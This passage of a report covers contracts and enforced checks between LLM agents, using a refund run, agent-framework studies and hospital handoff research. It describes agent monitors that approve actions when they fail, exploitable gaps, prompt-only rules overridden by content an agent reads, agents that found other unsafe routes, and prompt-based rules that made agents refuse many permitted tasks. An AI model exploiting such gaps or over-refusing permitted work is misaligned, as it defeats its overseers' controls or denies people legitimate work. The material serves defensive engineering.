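Other commentators took positions in between. Peter Ladkin (University of Bielefeld, 1998) considered the crash a requirements error and Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken, but agreed that engineers should document the ranges they assume. Robert Dewar, a programming-language expert, thought almost any additional care at this point would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel replied that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new context.

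The critics are right that "probably" was too strong. A written limit helps only if someone compares it with the new situation, and at Ariane both were missing from the documents that should have contained them. The inquiry board asked that every mission-critical device have a declaration of its limitations and that the specifications and tests include the trajectory.

The shop could make the same mistake by reusing B's instructions from an earlier refund run in which every customer paid in euros. If some customers now pay in Swiss francs, the old instructions may produce plausible but wrong amounts. If the contract includes a precondition that every order is in euros, the orchestrator can check the new orders against it.

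Ariane also shows why a failure report needs its own channel. When the guidance unit shut down, it sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data and used to steer. Similarly, if B writes 9999 in the amount column to show that it cannot calculate a customer's payment, C may pay that customer 99.99 euros.

### Agent Contracts and the division of budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a contract with seven parts:

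```
C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)
```

I and O specify the input and the output, and S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R limits resources such as money, searches and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and T limits the time. Φ lists the criteria for success, and Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

Φ gives each criterion a weight, and the agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a chosen threshold. This suits an essay better than a payment, because a delivery with the wrong total can still succeed if the correct total has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. For the refund run, the threshold should equal the sum of all the weights, so that every criterion is compulsory. None of the four possible end states (fulfilled, violated, expired and terminated) represents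 partial success either, so if C stops after 700 payments, the end state won't show that 700 customers already have their money.

The proposal is most useful for dividing a budget. An orchestrator with a total budget B may give its workers budgets b₁, b₂ and so on only if their sum does not exceed B. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by negotiation, or in proportion to the estimated difficulty ω of each part:

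```
bⱼ = ωⱼ / (ω₁ + ω₂ + …) × (B − reserve)
```

If agents A, B and C share 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 held in reserve, and their tasks have difficulties of 4, 3 and 2, they would get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens respectively. Unused tokens return to a common pool.

Ye and Tan tested their framework on small Gemini 2.5 models in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote programs for 70 problems and another reviewed them. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, compared with six rounds and no token limit without it. It reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Without the contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, which suggests that a few runaway attempts consumed much of the total. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9% with the contract. This difference is not statistically significant,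 but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

In the second experiment, three agents in a chain researched 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule, meaning that the workers' allotments never added up to more than the total. But one agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it, because the program can count a model call's tokens only after the call has finished. A reserve should therefore be large enough to cover at least one model call that uses many tokens.

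The other two experiments concern trade-offs between resource use and quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% under a tight limit on time and reasoning and 86% under a looser one. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens without a significant loss of quality, and one agent that had neither the threshold nor the limit never submitted an answer. The experiments support using contracts to prevent runaway resource use, but they don't show that contracts make the work more accurate.

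The budget rule also assumes that everyone knows what has been spent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how the rule fails when a message gets lost. For example, an orchestrator is allowed two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. The second worker pays. The first sends its payment, but the confirmation never arrives, so the orchestrator assumes that the worker has failed and gives its allowance to the second, which pays again. Then the first worker's payment goes through. The workers have made three payments instead of two, even though every allocation obeyed the rule. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof of what happened. Under C's contract, a timeout should therefore never free money for another agent to spend.

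### SEMAP's role contracts

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what agents exchange, whereas Ye and Tan mainly limit what agents may consume. In its protocol, SEMAP, each role has a contract with a name, required inputs and required outputs. A reviewer, for example, needs code and must return a review log. Every message names its sender and receiver and carries labelled objects instead of free text. A task moves through fixed stages, such as implementing and reviewing, and advances only after a verification step.

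Mao and colleagues compared SEMAP with teams built on an existing framework, MetaGPT, using two models, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3. A third model, GPT-4o, counted the failures in each run according to the three categories of the MAST taxonomy:

| Task | Failures with GPT-4.1 nano | Failures with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing single functions | 256 → 92 (−64.1%) | 112 → 34 (−69.6%) |
| Building whole programs | 103 → 90 (−12.6%) | 67 → 29 (−56.7%) |
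| Finding security flaws in C and C++ | 78 → 56 (−28.2%) | 48 → 44 (−8.3%) |
| Finding security flaws in Python | 38 → 20 (−47.4%) | 55 → 46 (−16.4%) |

Failures fell in every comparison. On single functions, failures caused by unclear specifications fell the most in number, from 137 to 39 with GPT-4.1 nano, as one would hope from a contract. But when the same model built whole programs, these failures fell only from 48 to 46.

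It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the contracts, because SEMAP also changes the messages and adds verification, and Mao and colleagues did not test the three changes separately. They counted labelled failures rather than tasks solved, and both models they used are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. The contracts also specify little. A required input counts as a precondition, so B could start as soon as it had a customer list, whatever the list contained.

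### The contract for agent B

For the refund run, the orchestrator needs the limits that Ye and Tan specify and the named inputs and outputs of SEMAP, plus conditions on the content. A full contract for B could look like this:

```
CONTRACT FOR AGENT B, REFUND RUN, VERSION 1

Objective
  Compute what the shop still owes each customer on A's list.
  Finance will review the amounts. C will pay them after approval.

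Inputs
  customers.csv, version 3, from agent A: one row per customer, with
    customer number, faulty order numbers, items, amounts charged in cents
  Pricing rules, version 12, from the accounting department
  Refunds already paid, from the payment records, as of 10:00 today
  Number of faulty orders, from the billing system

The preconditions are that no customer number appears twice, that the number of different orders in the list equals the billing system's number of faulty orders, and that every order is in euros.

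Deliverable
  refunds.csv: customer_number, amount_cents (whole number above 0),
    currency (EUR)
  exceptions.csv: customer_number, reason

The contract should state three postconditions. Every customer on A's list is in exactly one of the two files. `amount_cents` equals the amount charged, minus the correct price, minus any amount already refunded. The report gives the number of refunds and their sum in cents.

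Must not change
  Anything outside the folder refund-run/B

**Permissions**
The agent may read the four inputs, run calculations and write to refund-run/B. It has no access to names, addresses or the payment system. It may pass rows to a helper within this budget and these permissions.

Budget and deadline
  30,000 tokens; 30 minutes after the start

Stop rules
  Stop if a precondition fails, if an input changes version,
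  or if the rules give no price for more than 25 customers.

Report one status
  complete   B has dealt with every customer.
  partial    refunds.csv is correct but incomplete. The remaining
             customers are in exceptions.csv as "not computed".
  rejected   A precondition failed. Name it and deliver no files.
  failed     Nobody should use the files. Give the reason.

Blocker to pass on
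  Finance has not approved payment. Repeat this in every report.
```

With these preconditions, B would reject the list with fifteen duplicates that passed the row count. The count of faulty orders would also reveal missing customers in a list without duplicates. The count would not help if A and the billing system misidentified faulty orders in the same way.

The limit of 25 customers is about 2% of the list. A few odd cases are normal, but more than 25 probably means the pricing rules are wrong or incomplete, and B should not use its budget to document that one customer at a time. The "partial" status allows the finance department to start reviewing the finished refunds, whereas "failed" means no one should use them. The last field prevents B from describing the refunds as "ready to pay" when they are only ready for review.

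B's deliverable gives C an amount in whole cents and a currency, which meets those parts of C's precondition. Two other parts remain open. The approval must come from the finance department, and C must look up recent refunds again before paying, because B's information dates from 10:00.

### Work that is hard to specify

Refunds can be checked with arithmetic, but much of the work people delegate to agents can't. If the shop asks an agent why the billing fault happened, nobody can write down the right answer in advance, and a program can't check a postcondition such as "the explanation is correct".

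But a contract can still limit where the agent looks, what evidence it must return and when it must stop. The UT Austin slides give the example of an agent that has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that show it, and one minimal fix. It may not edit files or redesign the build system, and it stops once it has found one falsifiable cause or after 12 minutes. None of these terms requires knowing the cause in advance. For the billing fault, the orchestrator could give the agent one hour to return at most three possible causes, each with the order numbers that support it and an observation that would rule it out.

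This answers only part of the objection. An agent can satisfy such a contract with a well-documented but wrong cause, and the slides include no measurements of how often that happens. But the contract makes the mistake easier to find, because a reader can look up the order numbers instead of judging whether the explanation sounds convincing.

People also discover what they want as the work proceeds. In *AppSci-Bench*, human participants questioned the simulated business user throughout the job, with a median of more than 20 rounds of clarification per attempt, while the agents tended to ask their questions before building. A contract for open-ended work should therefore let the worker ask questions after starting, and the orchestrator should issue a new version of the contract whenever an answer changes the task. Otherwise the worker may follow the answer while a later check still applies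 the original text.

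## Turning promises into checks that a program enforces

So far, B's contract is only text. B will probably follow most of it, but if B ignores a clause, nothing happens until somebody notices the result. For each clause, the shop has to decide whether to trust B, have a program test the result, or restrict B's access so that it can't break the clause.

### Three strengths of enforcement

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* names three kinds of constraint. A prompt-only constraint is stated in the model's instructions, and no program checks whether the model obeyed. With a code-checked constraint, a program tests the value the model produces and rejects or repairs a bad one. The model cannot break a capability-bound constraint because it lacks the means to do so, such as a necessary tool.

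A constraint stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake, or when something it reads, such as a customer's email, leads it to do something else. A constraint checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. A confused or misled model can't break a capability-bound constraint just by ignoring an instruction, but an administrator can still grant the wrong permission, so the paper's claim that such a constraint does not fail at all is slightly too strong.

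The clauses of the refund contract, together with the blocker on payment, could be enforced like this:

| Clause | Level | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| B writes only to its own folder and sees neither names nor the payment system | Capability | B's account has no other access |
| C pays nothing without approval | Capability | C has no payment credentials until finance approves the file |
| A's list has no duplicates, the right number of orders and only euros | Code | A program tests the list before B starts |
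| Every customer is in exactly one file, in the agreed format | Code | A program compares the files with A's list |
| Each amount follows the formula | Code | A program recalculates it from the records |
| B stays within its budget and deadline | Code | A program counts tokens and minutes, and stops B |
| B stops if more than 25 customers have no price | Prompt, then code | B must notice while working; a program counts the exceptions afterwards |
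| B gives the true reason for each exception | Prompt only | A program can see that a reason is there, but not that it is true |

A sensible default is the strongest level that still lets the worker do its job. Capability limits only set whether an account has access to something, such as a folder, so they can't express a clause about amounts, which depends on the data.

C is a harder case than B because it must eventually be able to pay. A separate program can hold the credentials, confirm that finance has approved this exact file, and only then release them to C. That program could have a bug, but it is short enough for a person to read. If it crashes, C can't pay anyone. The orchestrator can also add the line "Finance has not approved payment" to B's report instead of relying on B to repeat it.

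### What 496 call sites enforce

Developers seldom enforce everything their programs rely on. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, published in October 2026, examines 496 call sites (places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply) in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In these systems, 48% of the model outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and no person saw 73% of those outputs.

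Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which are missing, and anyone who reads the code first tends to accept its omissions. The researchers therefore gave the work to four AI agents with separate contexts. The first read the code and described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the program checked it. The second saw only this description and derived the constraints each call needed, justifying each constraint with a concrete failure it would prevent. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it actually enforced. The fourth compared the expected contract with the implemented one. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, in full or in samples, making 17,428 judgments.

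The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Most often, the code contained a relevant check that covered only some values, conditions or paths, which was the case for 39% of all expected constraints. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code. For 5%, the program allowed exactly what the constraint forbade, and for 4% it applied the constraint too late or too weakly.

At 82% of the call sites, code ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of sites met their whole contract. That standard is strict, because a site has between five and six expected constraints on average and fails if it misses any of them. The median site met a third of its contract, which gives a better idea of the usual quality.

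Postconditions were the weakest part. Code enforced 97% of the postconditions that the programs had, but 72% of the expected ones were unmet, largely because programs checked a reply's form and not whether its content was acceptable. Sites whose outputs controlled the program were only slightly better protected than the others, with 61% of constraints unmet compared with 66%. Only 25% of the constraints that called for a capability limit had one.

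Ten recurring patterns explain 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. Each could also occur in the refund run:

| Pattern | Gaps | What it could look like in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | B starts work on a list with duplicates |
| Unchecked content | 253 | The gate accepts a refund that matches no order |
| Partial format check | 249 | The gate tests that there is an amount, but not that it is a whole number |
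| Incomplete instructions | 242 | The prompt doesn't tell B to subtract earlier refunds |
| Failure treated as approval | 146 | The approval lookup times out and C pays |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | C calls a transfer tool that nobody offered it |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | The gate tests B's own rows but not those from its helper |
| Faulty request | 93 | The program cuts off A's list before sending it to B |
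| Too much authority | 90 | B can edit the customer database |
| Request instead of a check | 43 | The prompt asks for whole cents and no program tests for them |

Treating a failure as approval is especially dangerous because the system appears to have a safeguard. An optional feature of Gemini CLI asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user", but the program also allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Five of the six paths through this code end in approval. A similar check in STORM, a system that writes articles, rejects a topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

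The researchers also tested which of the 1,697 gaps could cause security problems. In 114 of them, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a route to harm. These 114 gaps reflected 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers could trigger 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, although some variants still worked. The test left out gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a worse result, so it provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes such as a wrong refund.

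Closed-source systems may be better protected, and other analysts might expect somewhat different constraints. But the most common gaps don't depend on fine judgments about what a contract should contain, because a program that uses a model's output without checking its content has no protection against plausible errors.

### What a schema check misses

The simplest code check compares a file with a schema, a formal description of the file's fields, their types and their allowed values. A schema for `refunds.csv` would enforce the format in B's contract, rejecting 38.95, "39 euros", a negative amount or a missing currency. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. Even so, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* found 268 such simple rules that existed only in prompts.

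Suppose A's list contains five customers, numbered 20117 to 20121, and B delivers this file:

```
customer_number,amount_cents,currency
20117,3895,EUR
20118,39,EUR
20119,4210,EUR
20121,5600,EUR
20121,5600,EUR
```

Every row satisfies the schema, and the number of rows is right. But the shop owes 39 euros, not 39 cents, to customer 20118. An employee already refunded customer 20119 last week. Customer 20120 is missing, and customer 20121 would get the money twice.

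A stricter schema would help a little. It could require customer numbers to be unique, which would expose the duplicate. It could also set a minimum of 100 cents, which would catch the 39 but also reject a genuine refund of 80 cents. A schema can't catch the other three errors because it checks only the file itself. A program has to compare the file with A's list to find the missing customer, and with the billing and payment records to find the remaining two errors.

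### Checks written by the planner

Someone has to write these comparisons, possibly anew each time, because an orchestrator may divide each task differently. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the model that plans the task also writes the checks, so the worker does not set the tests for its own work.

The planner divides the task into sub-tasks and gives every input and output a fixed name and format. For each sub-task, it writes checks in Python where code can decide, and in ordinary language where a verifier model has to judge. The worker receives its own sub-task and the results it needs from earlier ones, but not the overall task. Its output must pass every check. If a check fails, the worker gets the error message and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner makes a new plan.

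One problem from a mathematics olympiad shows how such a check can help. The problem gives an equation in x with an unknown parameter a, and asks for a value of x that is never a solution, whatever a is:

```
(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0
```

The worker solved the equation for a, got a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and concluded that neither value could ever be a solution. A generic verifier agreed by the same reasoning. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substituted both values into the original equation. The left side is always 16 for x = 2 but always 0 for x = −2, so −2 is a solution for every a. After receiving this result, the worker corrected its answer to 2.

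Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a team that had no verification and with a team whose generic verifier only judged whether each output followed its instructions. In all three teams, GPT-4.1 planned and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the work. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Team without verification | Team with generic verifier | VeriMAP | VeriMAP, one pass only |
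|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Harder programs | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 89.2 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 32.0 |

VeriMAP did better than both other teams on every benchmark. On the hardest tasks, its lead over the single agent was only three of 74 programs and two of 500 olympiad problems.

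In the last column, VeriMAP had only one pass, so an output that failed a check still went to the next worker. The score fell by more than nine points on each of the two hardest benchmarks, and VeriMAP did worse than the single agent on three of the five. So the checks helped mainly by triggering another attempt. But VeriMAP still beat the generic verifier's team by 2 to 8 points when both had only one pass. Neither team's checks could change anything under that limit, so some of VeriMAP's advantage must come from its plans, with their named inputs and outputs.

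On the harder programs, the generic verifier accepted every solution, including 53 wrong ones. VeriMAP's checks accepted only 17 wrong solutions but rejected 16 correct ones.

VeriMAP did worse than the alternatives in some comparisons when stronger models did the planning. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the questions about news articles. The team without verification answered 74.2%, the team with a generic verifier 79.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 working alone 84.4%. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored ten points below the generic verifier on the same questions. Both models were better at writing short programs alone than with VeriMAP. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a task, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it. On olympiad problems, however, VeriMAP with o3 solved 68.4%, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone.

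The gains were more consistent in mathematics and harder programming, where code can check much of what matters. Nearly all the checks for the questions about news articles were in ordinary language. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and it's hard to say how newer ones would change the results, since better workers leave fewer errors to catch but better planners may write better checks. For the refund run, the planner could write the check that compares `refunds.csv` with A's list, and a person could review it once and reuse it.

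### Rules about the order of actions

VeriMAP checks a result after a worker has produced it, which is too late for a payment. ContrAgent, the system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (September 2026), checks each tool call before it runs. Its contracts use temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. The rule that C may pay only after approval would look like this:

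```
(¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay
```

The symbol ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". Under the rule, either C makes no payment until approval has occurred, or C never pays. A check that examines each call separately can't enforce this rule, because the same payment is forbidden before approval and permitted afterwards. For the same reason, it can't enforce a limit on the number of payments.

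ContrAgent turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks the relevant history and updates after every action. In the paper's example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but proposes a 50-dollar refund, the program blocks the call. It can then return a message that names the broken rule and suggests what to do next, so the agent can continue.

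The researchers tested ContrAgent on simulated customer service in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks were permitted under the written procedures and others were forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
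| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many tasks it should have completed. With ten or more rules, the agent given rules in its prompt completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the weaker agent completed fewer of the permitted tasks.

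These results show how well enforcement works when the rules are right. The researchers built the contracts from the same procedures the benchmark tests, and people reviewed them before use. The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, and the researchers attribute nearly all the misses to rules the contracts did not cover. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on. The method checks only the structure of tool calls, so it would not detect that C had sent customers a misleading explanation.

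Writing good rules is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates most of its main findings at the lowest level of certainty, and ContrAgent's much better results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the tasks and rules. The shop needs only a few rules for C, so a person can read them all and test each one on a payment it should block.

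### Checking the same condition twice

Meyer would object to C testing the amounts again before paying if a program had already tested them when B delivered them. His rule that only one side should check each condition was a response to defensive programming, in which every component tests everything just in case. He warned that if every function and every caller did this, the functions "would never perform any useful work". He preferred functions with strict preconditions, which can each do one job because their callers have already handled the unusual cases.

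The rule only forbids programmers to repeat a precondition as an extra test inside the function. It allows a separate mechanism to monitor the contract. According to Eiffel Software, developers can have contracts tested while a program runs, and preconditions are tested by default. A gate between two agents monitors their contract in much the same way.

Meyer's reasoning also assumes that the other side behaves consistently. As *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* points out, callers can rely on a function without checking it again because its code determines its behaviour. Once a programmer has corrected a function that removes duplicates, a second test for duplicates is nearly useless, but an agent that removed every duplicate yesterday may miss one today, so the second test will sometimes catch one.

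An experiment in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The system first proves, where it can, that an agent's plan obeys the rules, then checks every tool call as the agent carries out the plan. The experiment tested the system's parts separately on 50 airline tasks. With unverified plans, GPT-5.4 mini broke the rules 13 times and Gemini 3 Flash 27 times. Verifying the plans, and building them from tested parts, reduced this only to 12 and 22. With the tool-call check, neither model broke the rules, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

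The second check blocked exactly what the researchers counted as a violation, so the count of zero is unsurprising. The number of violations left after the first check is more informative. Some plans were only partly verified, and agents did not always follow their plans.

A second check also limits the damage when the first one misses something. *Specification of methods* (Norvell, 2009) compares such checks to fuses in a power circuit, because they make a faulty system fail before it does more harm and help locate the fault. If the refund run stops between B and C, no money has moved yet, and the shop knows to look at the work of A and B.

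But Meyer was right that extra checks can make a system worse. Gemini CLI has two further safeguards that block an action when a safety check crashes. They never take effect for the policy check described above, because that check has already turned every failure into an ordinary approval. Copies of a check can also become inconsistent. In another system, GPT Researcher, developers fixed a security flaw in two of the routines that display reports but missed a third.

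It is therefore better to write each condition once and run it wherever it's needed. Repeating a check is worthwhile if an agent did the first one, if the data may have changed since, or if the second check uses a different source. C's payment program should repeat the lookup of recent refunds, but it does not need to recalculate the amounts if `refunds.csv` is still identical to the version that passed the gate and that finance approved. Since a program has already tested A's list for duplicates, B can follow Meyer's advice and process the refunds without testing the list again.

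## What hospital studies found about handoffs

A program can check B's files but not whether C has understood B's report. For more than twenty years, hospital researchers have studied whether the person receiving a handoff understands it.

### Why shift changes endanger patients

In 1995, surgeons in Tampa, Florida, amputated a patient's wrong leg. A clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation, and the handoff between two nurses did not include this information. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) give this as an example of how a gap in a handoff can contribute to a disaster. They also list less dramatic consequences, such as a receiver who has a wrong picture of the current state, fails to anticipate a problem, drops work in progress or does it twice.

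A doctor who has spent a whole shift with the patients hands them over to a night doctor who has more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and less supervision. Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half* adds that people at the end of a shift may be tired and rushed, which makes them more likely to leave out something important. Limits on working hours reduce fatigue but create more handoffs. In UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the physician Vineet Arora calls this a trade-off between fatigue and familiarity.

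In a simulation in Geneva, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*) gave 30 hospital doctors a handoff of four patients, had them answer nurses' calls, and then asked them to hand six patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on a list of what each handoff should contain. On average, the participants conveyed 52% of the listed information, and only 37% of what they said was on the list. The more experienced participants, who averaged 6.5 more years of experience than the others, did no better. Other experts might have drawn up a somewhat different list, but that probably doesn't explain why the participants left out about half of the information.

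Handoffs can also leave it unclear who is in charge. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues read 74 safety reports from orthopaedic surgery for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Staff had failed to communicate properly in 40% of them, and one of the most common problems was confusion about which doctor was responsible.

### What I-PASS asks for

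I-PASS is the best-known remedy. Amy Starmer, a paediatrician in Boston, developed it with colleagues for doctors in training, and its letters stand for five elements. For an invented patient who has just had surgery on a broken shin, they might look like this:

| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | "He's a watcher." |
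| Patient summary | What happened, the treatment so far and the plan | "He broke his shin in a motorcycle accident and had surgery this afternoon." |
| Action list | What the receiver has to do | "Check the leg every two hours." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do then | "If the pain suddenly gets worse, call the surgeon at once. Pressure may be building up in the leg." |
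| Synthesis by receiver | A read-back of the main points, with a chance to ask questions | "So I check the leg every two hours and call the surgeon if the pain gets worse." |

Doctors without this training tend to focus on the summary. In Geneva, 97% of handoffs began with it, and 54% mentioned nothing that might go wrong. When participants received their patients at the start, all asked questions, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient.

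### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence for I-PASS is a 2014 study by Starmer, Spector and colleagues, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. It covered children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period.

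The five headings were only one part of what the hospitals introduced. Doctors in training attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and could work through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and a poster campaign promoted the method. Every patient was supposed to have both a written and an oral handoff.

Research nurses looked for errors by reviewing the medical records and orders five days a week and collecting reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. They often disagreed at first (Cohen's kappa was 0.47 for the type of incident) and settled these cases by discussion.

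Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, which made up almost half of the total at the start, did not change significantly. Oral handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

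The hospitals also differed widely, with initial rates ranging from 10.8 to 56.3 errors per 100 admissions. The rate fell significantly at six of the nine, including one where it dropped from 54.0 to 29.8. At two others it rose slightly, though not significantly. When the hospitals are weighted by admissions, the two with the highest initial rates account for about two thirds of the net reduction. I-PASS may therefore help most where error rates are highest, but unusually high rates also tend to fall without any intervention.

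### Did I-PASS cause the improvement?

The main criticism is that the study compared each hospital with its own past, without a comparison group of similar hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes during the same months could have contributed to the results. The Hospitalist (2015), a magazine for hospital doctors, concluded that this design cannot establish cause and effect. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in. The hospitals introduced the five headings, the training and the observation at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

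Starmer and her colleagues acknowledged these limits but thought I-PASS was the most likely explanation. Handoffs improved at the same time as safety, and the rate of unpreventable adverse events stayed about the same, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before I-PASS and 2.8 after. That steady rate makes it less likely that the nurses were recording fewer incidents of every kind. It does not rule out another safety effort, which would also have reduced only preventable harm. The link between better handoffs and fewer errors is also weaker than it looks, because handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not fall significantly.

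In a larger study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) introduced the programme at 32 hospitals. Twelve were community hospitals, and half of the 32 treated adults in internal medicine. External mentors coached each hospital. The share of oral handoffs that usually or always had all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written handoffs that did rose from 10% to 74%. Doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs. Major cases fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3.

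This study resolves the worry that I-PASS works only on children's wards with generous research funding, but it is another before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't settle whether I-PASS caused the results. Its measure of harm was also less reliable, because the researchers asked doctors who had just learned the method how often a bad handoff had hurt a patient, and only 59% replied. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

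A randomised trial in six Argentine intensive care units for children was a fairer test. The units adopted I-PASS in random order, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not yet done so. Handoffs became more complete, but the rate of preventable adverse events was the same with and without I-PASS, at 60.4 per 1,000 patient days. The result is statistically compatible with anything from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect on safety, but it doesn't support a fall as large as the 30% in the nine hospitals. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so they may catch many errors from poor handoffs that would be missed elsewhere.

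Stenquist and colleagues found a similar result in orthopaedic surgery. They built an I-PASS template into the electronic records at two trauma centres and examined 705 written handoffs. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved. But among 1,984 patients, they found no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. The sample may have been too small to detect a change, and these outcomes depend on much besides handoffs. The researchers also checked only whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate.

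Together, these studies give strong evidence that I-PASS makes handoffs more complete. The evidence that it prevents harm is weaker and comes mainly from the people who developed I-PASS.

### Keeping the format in use

Handoffs can also become less complete over time. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020) found in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* that the share of handoffs with a read-back at a children's hospital in West Virginia fell from 97% soon after staff adopted I-PASS to 25% eighteen months later. By then, the hospital had introduced software that arranged each patient's data under the I-PASS headings and filled in test results automatically. The doctors liked the software, but the researchers suspected that some doctors had stopped mentioning elements already on the screen. A one-hour refresher lecture raised the read-back rate only to 37%.

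In *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) report that experienced doctors at a busy hospital in Atlanta used a written tool based on I-PASS 45% of the time during a trial and stopped when it ended. In interviews, they objected to filling in a form for every stable patient, and some suspected that the night staff never read it. Many preferred to send a short chat message about the patients who worried them. In *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016) found that emergency department staff supported I-PASS, but most wanted one brief read-back after the whole list instead of one per patient. A single read-back saves time, but staff have to remember more before anyone corrects a misunderstanding.

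### Why senders think they were clear

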